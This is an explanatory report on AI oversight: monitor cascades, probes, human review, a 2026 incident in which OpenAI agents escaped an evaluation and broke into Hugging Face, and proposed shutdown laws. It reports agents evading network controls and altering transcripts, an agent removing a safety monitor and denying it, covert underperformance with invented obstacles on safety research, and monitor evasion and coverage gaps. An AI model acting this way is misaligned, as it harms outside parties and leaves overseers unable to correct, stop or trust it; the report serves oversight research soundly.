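The most obvious remedy is to send fewer alerts, which automated review can do. Cursor reports that its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it examines and that only about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user. Often the agent receives the reason for the block and finds another way to do the job. Claude Code works similarly and calls the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. In Yan's results, people who saw ten requests did no better than people who saw eighteen, so sending fewer alerts is not enough by itself, and a larger share of them must also be worth acting on. Drew and colleagues similarly suggest that hospitals adjust alarm limits to the individual patient and delay some alarms, so that a brief harmless change doesn't trigger one.

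A company can measure how well its reviewers catch dangerous commands by planting test cases, as Anthropic did. Airport security software does the same by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. The planted command must be unable to run. In Anthropic's study, only the displayed text changed, so approving it did nothing dangerous. A small test gives only a rough estimate. If a reviewer catches 18 of 20 planted cases, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. Regular tests may also keep reviewers alert by making dangerous cases less rare. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and the company adds 20 planted ones per 1,000, a reviewer would see a dangerous-looking command about once every 50 requests. Anthropic measured how often reviewers missed planted commands but did not test whether repeated planting would make them miss fewer.

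Another method is to record the reviewer's judgement before showing the machine's. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance, but it does not eliminate it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample and then saw an AI estimate. They changed their minds about whether the sample was above or below a 25% cut-off in only 67 of 560 assessments, but 38 of those changes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, and 29 did the reverse. For the coding agent, the engineer could list the tables to delete before seeing the agent's list. Software could then compare the two lists more reliably than a tired person could.

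A second reviewer, like a second monitor, helps only if the two make different mistakes. Suppose that two reviewers like the fairly good one in the table can each stop the action, and that their errors are independent. Together they miss 1% of harmful actions and wrongly refuse nearly 10% of harmless ones. With the costs used earlier, including the cost of both reviews, asking them is worthwhile when the probability that the action is harmful is between about 0.02% and 7.4%. With one reviewer, the upper limit was 0.9%. A second reviewer who can see that a colleague has already approved the request will probably not be independent.

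The second opinion can also come from a machine. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on the average rating of three language models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial tested the two aids together, so it doesn't show which one helped. It is still the best direct evidence here for a remedy against bad advice from a language model.

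Reviewers need the authority to refuse, but Green points out that judges and other officials usually have it already. They may instead lack time, or an employer who will accept the consequences. Under time pressure, the pathologists still made harmful changes about 7% of the time, but the resulting errors seemed to be larger. The experiment with 2,784 people suggests that fewer reviewers will refuse if approving takes one click and refusing requires a written explanation and a call to a manager. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's on-call staff reviewed a genuine warning and let the evaluation continue. Permission to stop it would have helped only if they also had enough information to see why they should.

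### What the reviewer should see

The engineer reviewing the held delete command needs to know which tables it would remove, how many rows they contain, whether anything has used them recently, whether a backup exists, and what the original request was. These facts reveal the mistake, which the engineer couldn't see from the command alone or from a message that the agent has "requested elevated database access".

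The agent's own justification is of limited use in deciding whether to approve an action. Anthropic removes Claude's explanations from the record that the auto-mode classifier reads, so that they can't sway it toward approval. When Anthropic's engineers put those explanations and the tool outputs back in, the classifier did worse on their test of overeager actions. People may have the same weakness. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that biased answers from a model held back physicians' performance, and that showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect. According to research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone, but can otherwise increase it. A good explanation therefore points the reviewer to something they can check, such as the row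 count.

A probe's score is hard to explain. Software can list how much each number in the activation contributed to it, but the numbers have no labels, so an engineer would learn nothing from the list. Showing which tokens scored highest is more helpful, especially for dismissing false alarms. If "emergency" set off an alert on text about food delivery and emergency exits, a reviewer who saw that would understand the mistake at once. A system like GAVEL can also name the elements that triggered a rule, such as making a threat. Tools that translate activations into sentences are easier still to read, but the sentences may be wrong, and a fluent account of what the model was "thinking" could be very persuasive even then.

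Reviewers can also easily misread a score of 0.97 as a 97% chance of harm, when the true figure might be 8%. An operator could show what share of past alerts at that level turned out to be harmful. It may be better still to withhold the score until the reviewer has recorded a first judgement. The reviewer would still know about the alert but would have to look at the command to decide.

### What review costs users and staff

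Human reviewers read what a user may have thought only a machine would see. Monitors for high-stakes conversations make this more intrusive because they are designed to select medical and personal ones. An operator can limit the intrusion by showing the reviewer only the held action and the facts needed to judge it, removing names, and logging who opened each case. But the reviewer still needs enough context, because a remark that seems alarming alone may be harmless in the full conversation. Review is more intrusive when the AI provider's staff read strangers' chats than when the user is the reviewer. With the coding agent, for example, the engineer already has access to the database and the conversation.

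Reviewing alerts can also harm the reviewers. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to American content moderators, who had said that viewing violent and abusive material damaged their mental health. Reviewers of alerts about violence or child abuse see similar material, and the software sends them the worst of it. Measures such as blurring images, rotating staff and limiting hours reduce exposure, but each person can then handle fewer cases, so the queue grows.

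Supervising agents is tiring even when the material is harmless. Most of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said agents had lightened their workload, but many found supervising them mentally demanding. The survey also asked what would persuade developers to give agents more freedom, and in more than half of the answers they wanted agents with firm limits, visible actions or reversible effects. Each of these would also mean fewer decisions depend on a person paying attention at the right moment.

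## Layered monitoring in use at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies use their own models, often in large numbers, to write code and run experiments. OpenAI and Anthropic both monitor this internal work and have published accounts of how they do it. Most of the figures come from the companies, and outside evaluators have checked only some of them.

### Four automated layers, then people

The system that OpenAI described on 29 October 2026 is a cascade with four automated layers, numbered from 0:

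- Layer 0: activation probes;
- Layer 1: a language model that reviews the session;
- Layer 2: an agent that investigates the case;
- Layer 3: a wider automated investigation.

People then decide how to respond.

Suppose the coding agent is used at OpenAI and has just deleted the production tables. A probe might give the session a high score. The reviewing model could identify from the session that the engineer had asked to delete only test tables. An investigating agent could look for facts outside the session, such as what the tables held, and a wider investigation could check whether other agents had done the same. These steps would not restore the tables. The system is meant to let responders intervene before an incident grows, which takes longer than holding a single command.

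The probes seem to be a recent addition. In September, according to the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI was still investigating activation monitoring and other alternatives to reading a model's written reasoning.

According to a press summary of the October description, a random 5% of the sessions that raise no flag go on to closer review anyway. If a new kind of misconduct never raises a flag, the chance that the sample includes at least one of n such sessions is

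1 − 0.95ⁿ

The chance that the sample includes at least one relevant session is 5% if there is one such session, about 51% if there are 14 and 90% if there are 45, so sampling is much more likely to catch repeated behavior than a single act.

### OpenAI's own tests

OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has people try to defeat the monitors. According to the press summary, the system flagged 91.4% of recorded incidents at its lowest level of concern or higher, rated 79.6% as urgent, and missed 8.6%. Only the most severe alerts wake somebody at night, so the 79.6% figure is the better guide to whether anyone would have stopped the agent in time.

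The share rated urgent depended heavily on the reviewing model, falling to as little as 20.4% with weaker reviewers, about a quarter of the best result. An operator who saved money on the reviewer could lose most of the urgent alerts.

This makes it harder to guard against a reviewer that shares the agent's faults. The strongest available reviewer is likely to be closely related to the model it checks, and might accept the same behaviour or even help conceal it. When GPT-5.4 Thinking was the main reviewer of OpenAI's internal coding agents, a researcher at the company said that OpenAI ran several monitors on each session, including older models. Older models may err more independently, but they may also miss more if they are weaker.

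Recorded incidents are also a favourable test, because somebody had to notice each one for it to be recorded. A catch rate does not measure false alarms.

### The Hugging Face incident

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's chain-of-thought monitors were not running on the cybersecurity evaluations involved. OpenAI had also reduced other safeguards on these evaluations to measure what the models could do. It says it was already monitoring many of its frontier training runs and most of its internal coding work.

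People and ordinary security tools did see parts of what was happening. The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives the sequence:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, as well as forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June came the security alert after which on-call staff let the evaluation continue.
- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the server that supplied software packages. They rebuilt it, and evaluations resumed on 7 July.
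- On 8 July, agents were on the internet again.
- At 04:38 UTC on 11 July, a Hugging Face server disclosed its internal configuration to them.
- On 19 July, a security tool reported unusual requests involving OpenAI's own credentials. Staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

More than eight days passed between the first breach of Hugging Face and the alert that led OpenAI to stop the evaluations. Staff had shut down the known workloads of the main model's family by 23 July, but found one last version, which had little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July.

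OpenAI ran its newer monitors on records of the incident and estimated that they would have given more than a day's warning. According to the press summary, the alert would have come about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the outside breach. That roughly fits the technical report, in which an agent got past the outbound network controls late on 9 July.

The replay is good evidence that the agents' reasoning and actions contained enough to raise an alarm, but weaker evidence that the alarm would have worked. OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so the replay may overstate how well they would have performed at the time. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, objects that detecting misconduct in one transcript is different from raising a useful alert among millions.

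The June decision is the other reason for caution, since an earlier alert in July might have met the same response.

OpenAI has since changed the rule that responders follow. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of discovering concerning activity. The most severe alerts page them at any hour, and they should now pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

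If both deadlines are met, a pause happens within about an hour. That would have been fast enough to act on a warning that came 30 hours ahead. It would also have interrupted the agents inside Hugging Face, because they took almost 13 hours to get from one compromised server component to administrator access across several clusters. But agents had obtained the first secrets from Hugging Face three minutes after uploading a malicious file, too soon for anyone to answer a page.

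In August, OpenAI was working on software that would terminate an evaluation if the people it paged did not respond. The eventual goal was fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. OpenAI was also building tools to find and halt evaluations across the company by type of workload, agent or task. On 9 November it introduced Control Room, which it describes on its *Safety* news page as a way to track and stop AI workloads.

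The company also expanded its monitoring and now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluations that involve tool use and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For models in Astra's class, the requirement extends to all internal use with tools.

### Automatic stops in products

OpenAI's safety overview says that the company also uses significant computing power to monitor every external request in which Astra uses tools, with a system similar to its internal one. OpenAI regards the model's own alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer.

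OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists monitoring and also safeguards that can stop a request automatically. Some classifiers block dangerous cybersecurity tasks before they reach the model. In the coding product Codex, an optional "auto-review" mode has a second model examine tool calls that need elevated permissions. The second model checks each of these calls before it runs and can block it or ask the user.

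OpenAI ran auto-review on some of the transcripts from the Hugging Face incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. In a second preliminary test, the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the production software and instructions. This suggests that the stripped-down evaluation was much more dangerous than ordinary use, though OpenAI designed the second test after the incident and measured the result itself.

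### When a model's reasoning reveals less

Most of these layers depend on text, and Astra's text reveals less than its predecessor's. The system card reports how well a model can control what it writes in its reasoning when told to follow a constraint. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time. Sol succeeded 16.1% of the time, and GPT-5.5 Thinking only 1.7%. A model that can do this on request may also be able to keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning.

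OpenAI compared monitors that saw only the reasoning, only the actions, or both. Astra sometimes evaded those that saw only its reasoning, partly by writing less when it knew of the monitor and was doing something wrong. The production monitor sees both, which makes evasion harder. When testers had Astra secretly solve mathematical problems alongside its main task, a monitor that saw everything and was set up to look for irrelevant mathematics always detected the hidden work. OpenAI takes this as evidence that Astra cannot hide complicated reasoning inside innocent text. That evidence does not cover misconduct that needs little reasoning.

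The decline in readability also makes Astra's flag count hard to compare with Sol's. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, which could mean that it behaved better, revealed less, or both. OpenAI's other tests do show Astra respecting security boundaries more often.

Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, called the ability to monitor reasoning a core part of the company's strategy with "no good substitute now", according to Transformer. OpenAI warns in the system card that if later models decline in the same way, it would soon have much less confidence in detecting many kinds of misbehaviour. This is a strong reason to put probes in front of the text monitors, although it still has to be shown that probes can catch misbehaviour that the text no longer reveals.

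### Poor work that looks like honest failure

A model can also do harm by working badly, without running any forbidden command that a monitor could detect. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published on 4 November 2026, reports that Astra did this on some safety research. Staff saw it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles without saying that it objected to the task.

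The researchers gave Astra matched coding tasks, presented either as safety research or as research to make models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the tasks were presented as safety research, compared with about 16% otherwise. GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference. Astra's drop coincided with ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but the researchers did not find the exact cause.

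OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. In a single session, a deliberate failure can look like an honest failure on a hard task, especially when honest attempts usually fail too. Distinguishing a 10% success rate from a 16% one with reasonable confidence takes about 500 independent items of each kind. A reviewer that reads one session at a time cannot make that comparison, however capable it is, so someone has to collect matched tasks and compare the totals, as the researchers did here.

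A probe might help detect deliberate underperformance if the model's activations represent the decision to hold back. But the role-play deception probe that Yoo and Skapars tested did little better than chance on this behavior, so a developer cannot assume that an existing probe would catch it.

*Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) mentions an Astra agent at OpenAI that removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. A separate log of the removal can contradict that denial, but there is no comparable event to log when an agent stops trying.

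### Keeping monitor results out of the reward

OpenAI keeps monitor results out of individual training rewards because penalizing the model for each flag would also reward it for avoiding flags. Suppose 100 training sessions contain cheating, and the monitor flags 80 of them. If each flag lowers the reward, the 20 unflagged sessions score best, and training makes whatever they had in common more likely. The monitor might then flag fewer sessions while the cheating continued, as happened with some models in *The Obfuscation Atlas*.

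OpenAI uses methods other than its monitors to train against bad behaviour. Its plans after the Hugging Face incident include graders that assess how a model completed a task, and rewards for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible. Keeping the monitors out of training lets the company use them to check whether the training worked.

The separation can't be complete, because OpenAI also plans to set thresholds at which misbehaviour during training leads staff to contain the model or change the training. If staff restarted a run whenever alerts were common and kept the run with the fewest, they would still favour models that avoid alerts. This pressure would be far weaker than a penalty in every session, because staff make only a handful of such choices, while training uses an enormous number of rewards. It is still a reason to keep some tests out of those choices.

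A model's reasoning can become less readable even when monitors are kept out of the training reward. OpenAI says it put no direct training pressure on Astra's chain of thought and attributes the decline in readability mainly to greater capability.

### What outsiders checked at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026 to examine its monitoring of internal agents. The researchers could read the code and the monitor's instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. The system they examined was an earlier version of the one OpenAI described in October.

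Constantin reports an estimated coverage of 99.2% for internal Codex agents, close to OpenAI's own earlier figure of 99.9% for internal coding traffic. But across all agent traffic from the company's strongest models, only an estimated 75% to 94% was eligible for monitoring. Some eligible traffic was also missed, including about 10% of eligible Codex traffic from May to July, because of a gap that staff found before the review and fixed during it.

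The system they examined did not cover reinforcement learning runs when they arrived, although OpenAI says it had been monitoring many such runs before the incident. The two statements may refer to different monitors. Either way, a high coverage figure for coding agents was a poor indication of coverage across the company, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in a part that was not covered.

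The evaluators also found several ways an agent could have avoided the monitor, including one that would have hidden hundreds of actions. They could not establish whether any agent had used one weakness to postpone its checks. OpenAI says it has patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

The same two organisations had investigated the Hugging Face incident over six days at OpenAI. Besides the transcripts, the agents had left about 1.2 million file fragments on their message board. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR had AI read most of this material and spent roughly $400,000 doing so. The investigators then had to worry about whether their AI was describing the other AI accurately. Henry adds that they could not question the main model, which OpenAI told them was unavailable even to its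 own researchers.

OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors and graders use. METR, however, found altered transcripts and could not rule out more skilful tampering that it had missed. The two may have looked at different records. Either way, a monitor is safer if its log comes from software that the agent cannot write to.

Outside tests of Astra before its release also left gaps. UK AISI found it by far the best of OpenAI's models at solving problems without written reasoning, but could not finish testing how well monitors work on Astra as an agent. Apollo Research also had early access. Transformer reports that Apollo found its tests less informative because Astra so often recognised them as tests.

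### Anthropic's disclosures and METR's review

Anthropic monitors its models' conduct inside the company separately from the cascade that screens customers' requests. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers this internal monitoring in an appendix and divides the safeguards into two groups. Asynchronous monitoring reviews activity after it happens, including activity during training and evaluations. Blocking measures act beforehand and include sandboxes, classifiers, reviews of proposed code changes and protection of the model's weights.

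The division matters because the report treats reversible and irreversible threats separately. A monitor that reads a session afterwards can help staff undo a bad code change, but it can't retrieve stolen weights, so that theft has to be blocked.

Anthropic's stated confidence also depends on the kind of misalignment. It considers catastrophic harm "likely to be mitigated" if the misalignment is already known or appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated if the misalignment is severe, unknown and present in all contexts. A plausible reason is that such misalignment could also affect copies of the model that help with monitoring.

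In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

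METR also judged the monitoring to be weaker than it appears from the public version of Anthropic's report, because of examples that Anthropic had left out. Readers of that version cannot check this conclusion, but it shows how much a company's choice of what to publish can affect an outsider's estimate.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it did not include tests of the monitors like those METR and Redwood ran at OpenAI. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review. It made no redactions, and METR says its conclusions did not change during Anthropic's checks before publication.

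Later reviews should have more information. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Under this arrangement, Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis.

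## Who may order a shutdown, and what the law requires

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly decide for themselves when to stop their models. A law can require companies to have a working shutdown switch, and it can give someone outside the company the authority to order its use. The European Union's rule on human oversight requires a switch for certain uses of AI. Some American proposals from 2026 would do both, but none had become law by early December.

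### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Some are high-risk because of their purpose, such as hiring, credit scoring, policing or running critical infrastructure. Others are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as lifts. The supplier must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to

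- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

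The organisation that uses the system appoints the overseers, and Article 26 requires it to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system, but sets no minimum for how many errors they must catch. Reviewers in experiments often approve dangerous commands, so whether human review meets this requirement will depend heavily on how regulators and courts interpret "effectively".

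Article 14 does not require anyone to monitor a model's internals. A supplier could use a probe to help overseers notice anomalies, or rely on outputs and logs instead. The article would not normally cover the coding agent in the database example, because tidying a company's order tables is not one of the listed purposes.

The duties for listed purposes were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus came into force six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties for safety components in regulated products will now apply from 2 August 2028.

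The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots and coding agents. Article 93 lets the European Commission tell a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model, and the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply.

### California, from SB 1047 to the new recommendations

California's legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) in 2024. The bill would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown." The developer would have controlled the shutdown and set the conditions for using it in its own safety protocol.

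Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost but ignored how risky their uses were. In his veto message, quoted in a California State Assembly committee analysis, he agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

Newsom returned to the idea on 18 September 2026, amid alarm over rogue AI agents, as Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. His executive order commissioned recommendations on a shutdown power but did not create that power. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) names four advisers and lists two of the ideas under consideration: making companies develop an emergency shutoff and placing independent verifiers inside them.

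The recommendations followed on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would need verified protocols for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that the state could use this power if a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. Developers of large systems would also have to demonstrate that they can shut those systems down, and would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

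Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly. A statute would have to specify which official can order a shutdown, what evidence is enough and how a company can appeal.

Congress might limit what California can do. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would in its original form bar states from imposing new obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not bar shutdown orders, but without incident reports a state would often not know when to order a shutdown. One of the bill's sponsors has since outlined a version that would keep stricter state laws.

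### The federal bills

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would require companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off all users or a single account, and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules within 90 days.

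The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Such an incident has to happen outside red-teaming or other structured testing, and it can take four forms:

- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
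- it conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The response must be proportionate. The company must carry out the order as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where it can, and confirm that it has complied. The department then checks this, inspecting the site if necessary.

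A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also petition a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

A company that defies an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. The smallest companies the bill covers have $500 million a year in revenue from the technology, or about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine is roughly fifteen times their daily revenue. For a company with $50 billion a year, the maximum is about 15% of daily revenue.

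The bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends in early January, when unfinished bills expire. House Democrats have elected him chair of their caucus, so he will be well placed to reintroduce it.

Feldgoise and colleagues list two more federal proposals for AI kill switches, Senate bill 5417 and a House bill from Representative Tom Kean, a New Jersey Republican. They note that only some of the current proposals would let officials order the use of a switch.

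| Measure | Who may order a stop | On what grounds | Against whom | Appeal | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14, EU AI Act | Overseers appointed by the organisation using the system | Their own judgement | The high-risk system they oversee | None needed, since the organisation stops its own system | Applies from December 2027 and August 2028 |
| SB 1047, California | The developer | Conditions in its own safety protocol | Its own large models | None needed, since the developer stops its own model | Vetoed in 2024 |
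| California's recommendations | The state | An emergency in which the company refuses to act | AI developers | For the legislature to settle | No bill yet |
| Lieu and Moran's bill | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | Companies with large commercial models | To the Secretary, then a federal appeals court | In committee |

### Would the federal bill have covered Hugging Face?

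Lieu and Moran's bill might not cover the break-in that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast points out that the break-in began inside a structured test, using a model OpenAI had not released, while the bill is aimed at systems that companies offer to others. The bill exempts red-teaming, but defines it as taking place "in a controlled environment", so the government could argue that the exemption didn't apply once the agents had left theirs. However, the bill also exempts "other structured testing", which it doesn't define.

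The department could fix part of this itself by revising which companies and systems the law covers, but only Congress could change the definition of a covered incident. The revenue test may leave another gap. If "such technology" means a particular model, the law would not cover a model in the year it is released, when its developer has the least experience with it, because the model earned nothing the year before.

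Even if the law had applied, an official order would probably have come too late. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, so a report within 15 days could have arrived as late as 4 August, six days after staff shut down the last version of the main model involved. Under California's 48-hour limit, the report would have been due by 22 July, when the agents had already been inside Hugging Face's systems for days.

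Government orders are therefore a poor substitute for automatic stops. They are better suited to cases where a company knows about a danger and won't act, which is the situation California's recommendations describe.

### The dispute over government shutdown powers

Supporters want the authority in place before an emergency. In a statement published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, one supporter argues that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down, and praises the sponsors for acting "before a crisis forces the question". Another supporter quoted there argues that developers who can stop their agents will win customers in higher-stakes markets. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation calls the bill a commonsense safeguard (MacKenzie, *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*).

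Requiring companies to have a shutdown switch is the easier half to defend. It gives officials no new power over a company's products, and a company that can't quickly stop its own model has a problem whatever the government does.

The power to order a shutdown is more contentious. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* questions whether anyone knows what evidence would justify an order, who may give one, or whether the shutdown procedure has been tested. DW objects that Lieu's bill would still rely on private companies cooperating. Fines and inspections partly address this objection, but they don't help if the company has lost control of the model.

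Others doubt that the switch would work. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* warns that models can resist being switched off by copying themselves, hiding their motives or disabling the switch, and that testers have seen them try all three. The bill treats sabotage of a shutdown as grounds for an order, but if that order is another shutdown, carrying it out requires a switch the model hasn't disabled. That might be the power supply at a data centre owned by a different company, which the bill may not cover.

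A stop can also harm people who had nothing to do with the incident. Lieu's bill directs the department, when it writes the rules, to consider this harm, including the risk to critical infrastructure, and the option of moving customers to an earlier version of the model. The department only has to consider these points, so the final rules could leave them out.

The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June, under an order that Anthropic considered unjustified, shows that fears about misuse of shutdown orders are plausible. Under Lieu's bill, the same department would decide whether an incident had occurred, order the shutdown and hear the first appeal. Court review and a required report to Congress would provide some check, but only after the shutdown.

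### What a workable rule must specify

A rule first needs a trigger that people can measure in time to act. Lieu's bill shows how hard such a trigger is to write. Officials can measure ten deaths or $100 million in damage, but only after the harm has happened. A model could conceal an intention much earlier, but researchers have no reliable way to establish what a model intends. The definition of loss of control is also hard to apply. If the coding agent deletes the production tables by mistake, one official might call it a loss of control in a high-stakes setting, while another might call it an ordinary software error.

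The better triggers for a shutdown are events that leave a record outside the model, such as an agent using credentials nobody gave it, connecting to a network its operator had blocked, or switching off its own monitor. A probe's score could start an investigation, but it would be a weak legal basis for a shutdown because the same score can mean something different after a model update.

The rule also has to name the person responsible for each shutdown switch and a deputy who can act at night. Officials need these names before an incident because the developer, the cloud company and the customer may each control a different part of the system.

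Regular drills are the only way to know that a switch works, because a switch nobody uses can break without anyone noticing. Engineers have a simple approximation for this. If a device fails silently once every M years on average, and staff test it every T years and repair it at once, the share of time it is broken is about

T / (2M)

A shutdown switch that fails once in five years would be broken about 10% of the time with yearly drills, but 0.8% of the time with monthly ones. AI companies change their software constantly, which could make failures much more common. If the switch failed twice a year, it would be broken about 8% of the time even with monthly drills, so a company should also test it after every major update.

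A useful drill measures the time from the order to the system's last action, using logs the system can't alter. In Khan's tests, some actions finished after the software had listed them as cancelled, so the software's own report is not enough. Stopping a whole commercial service every month would be disruptive, so most drills could move a small share of traffic to an older model, with a full shutdown less often. California's recommendations would at least make developers demonstrate a shutdown, while Lieu's bill requires them to maintain the capability but not to practise using it.

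Finally, someone has to decide when the system may run again. OpenAI resumed its evaluations too soon in July, and agents were back on the internet a day later. A restart rule should therefore require evidence that the original route no longer works, and approval from someone outside the team waiting to resume its work.

A shutdown can also last too long. Lieu's bill gives an order no end date, and 48 hours is probably too short for a company to find the cause of an incident and show that the problem is fixed. An order could instead lapse after, say, two weeks unless the government showed that the danger remained. The company could then restart with a few users and restore full access only if the monitors detected no repeat of the problem.
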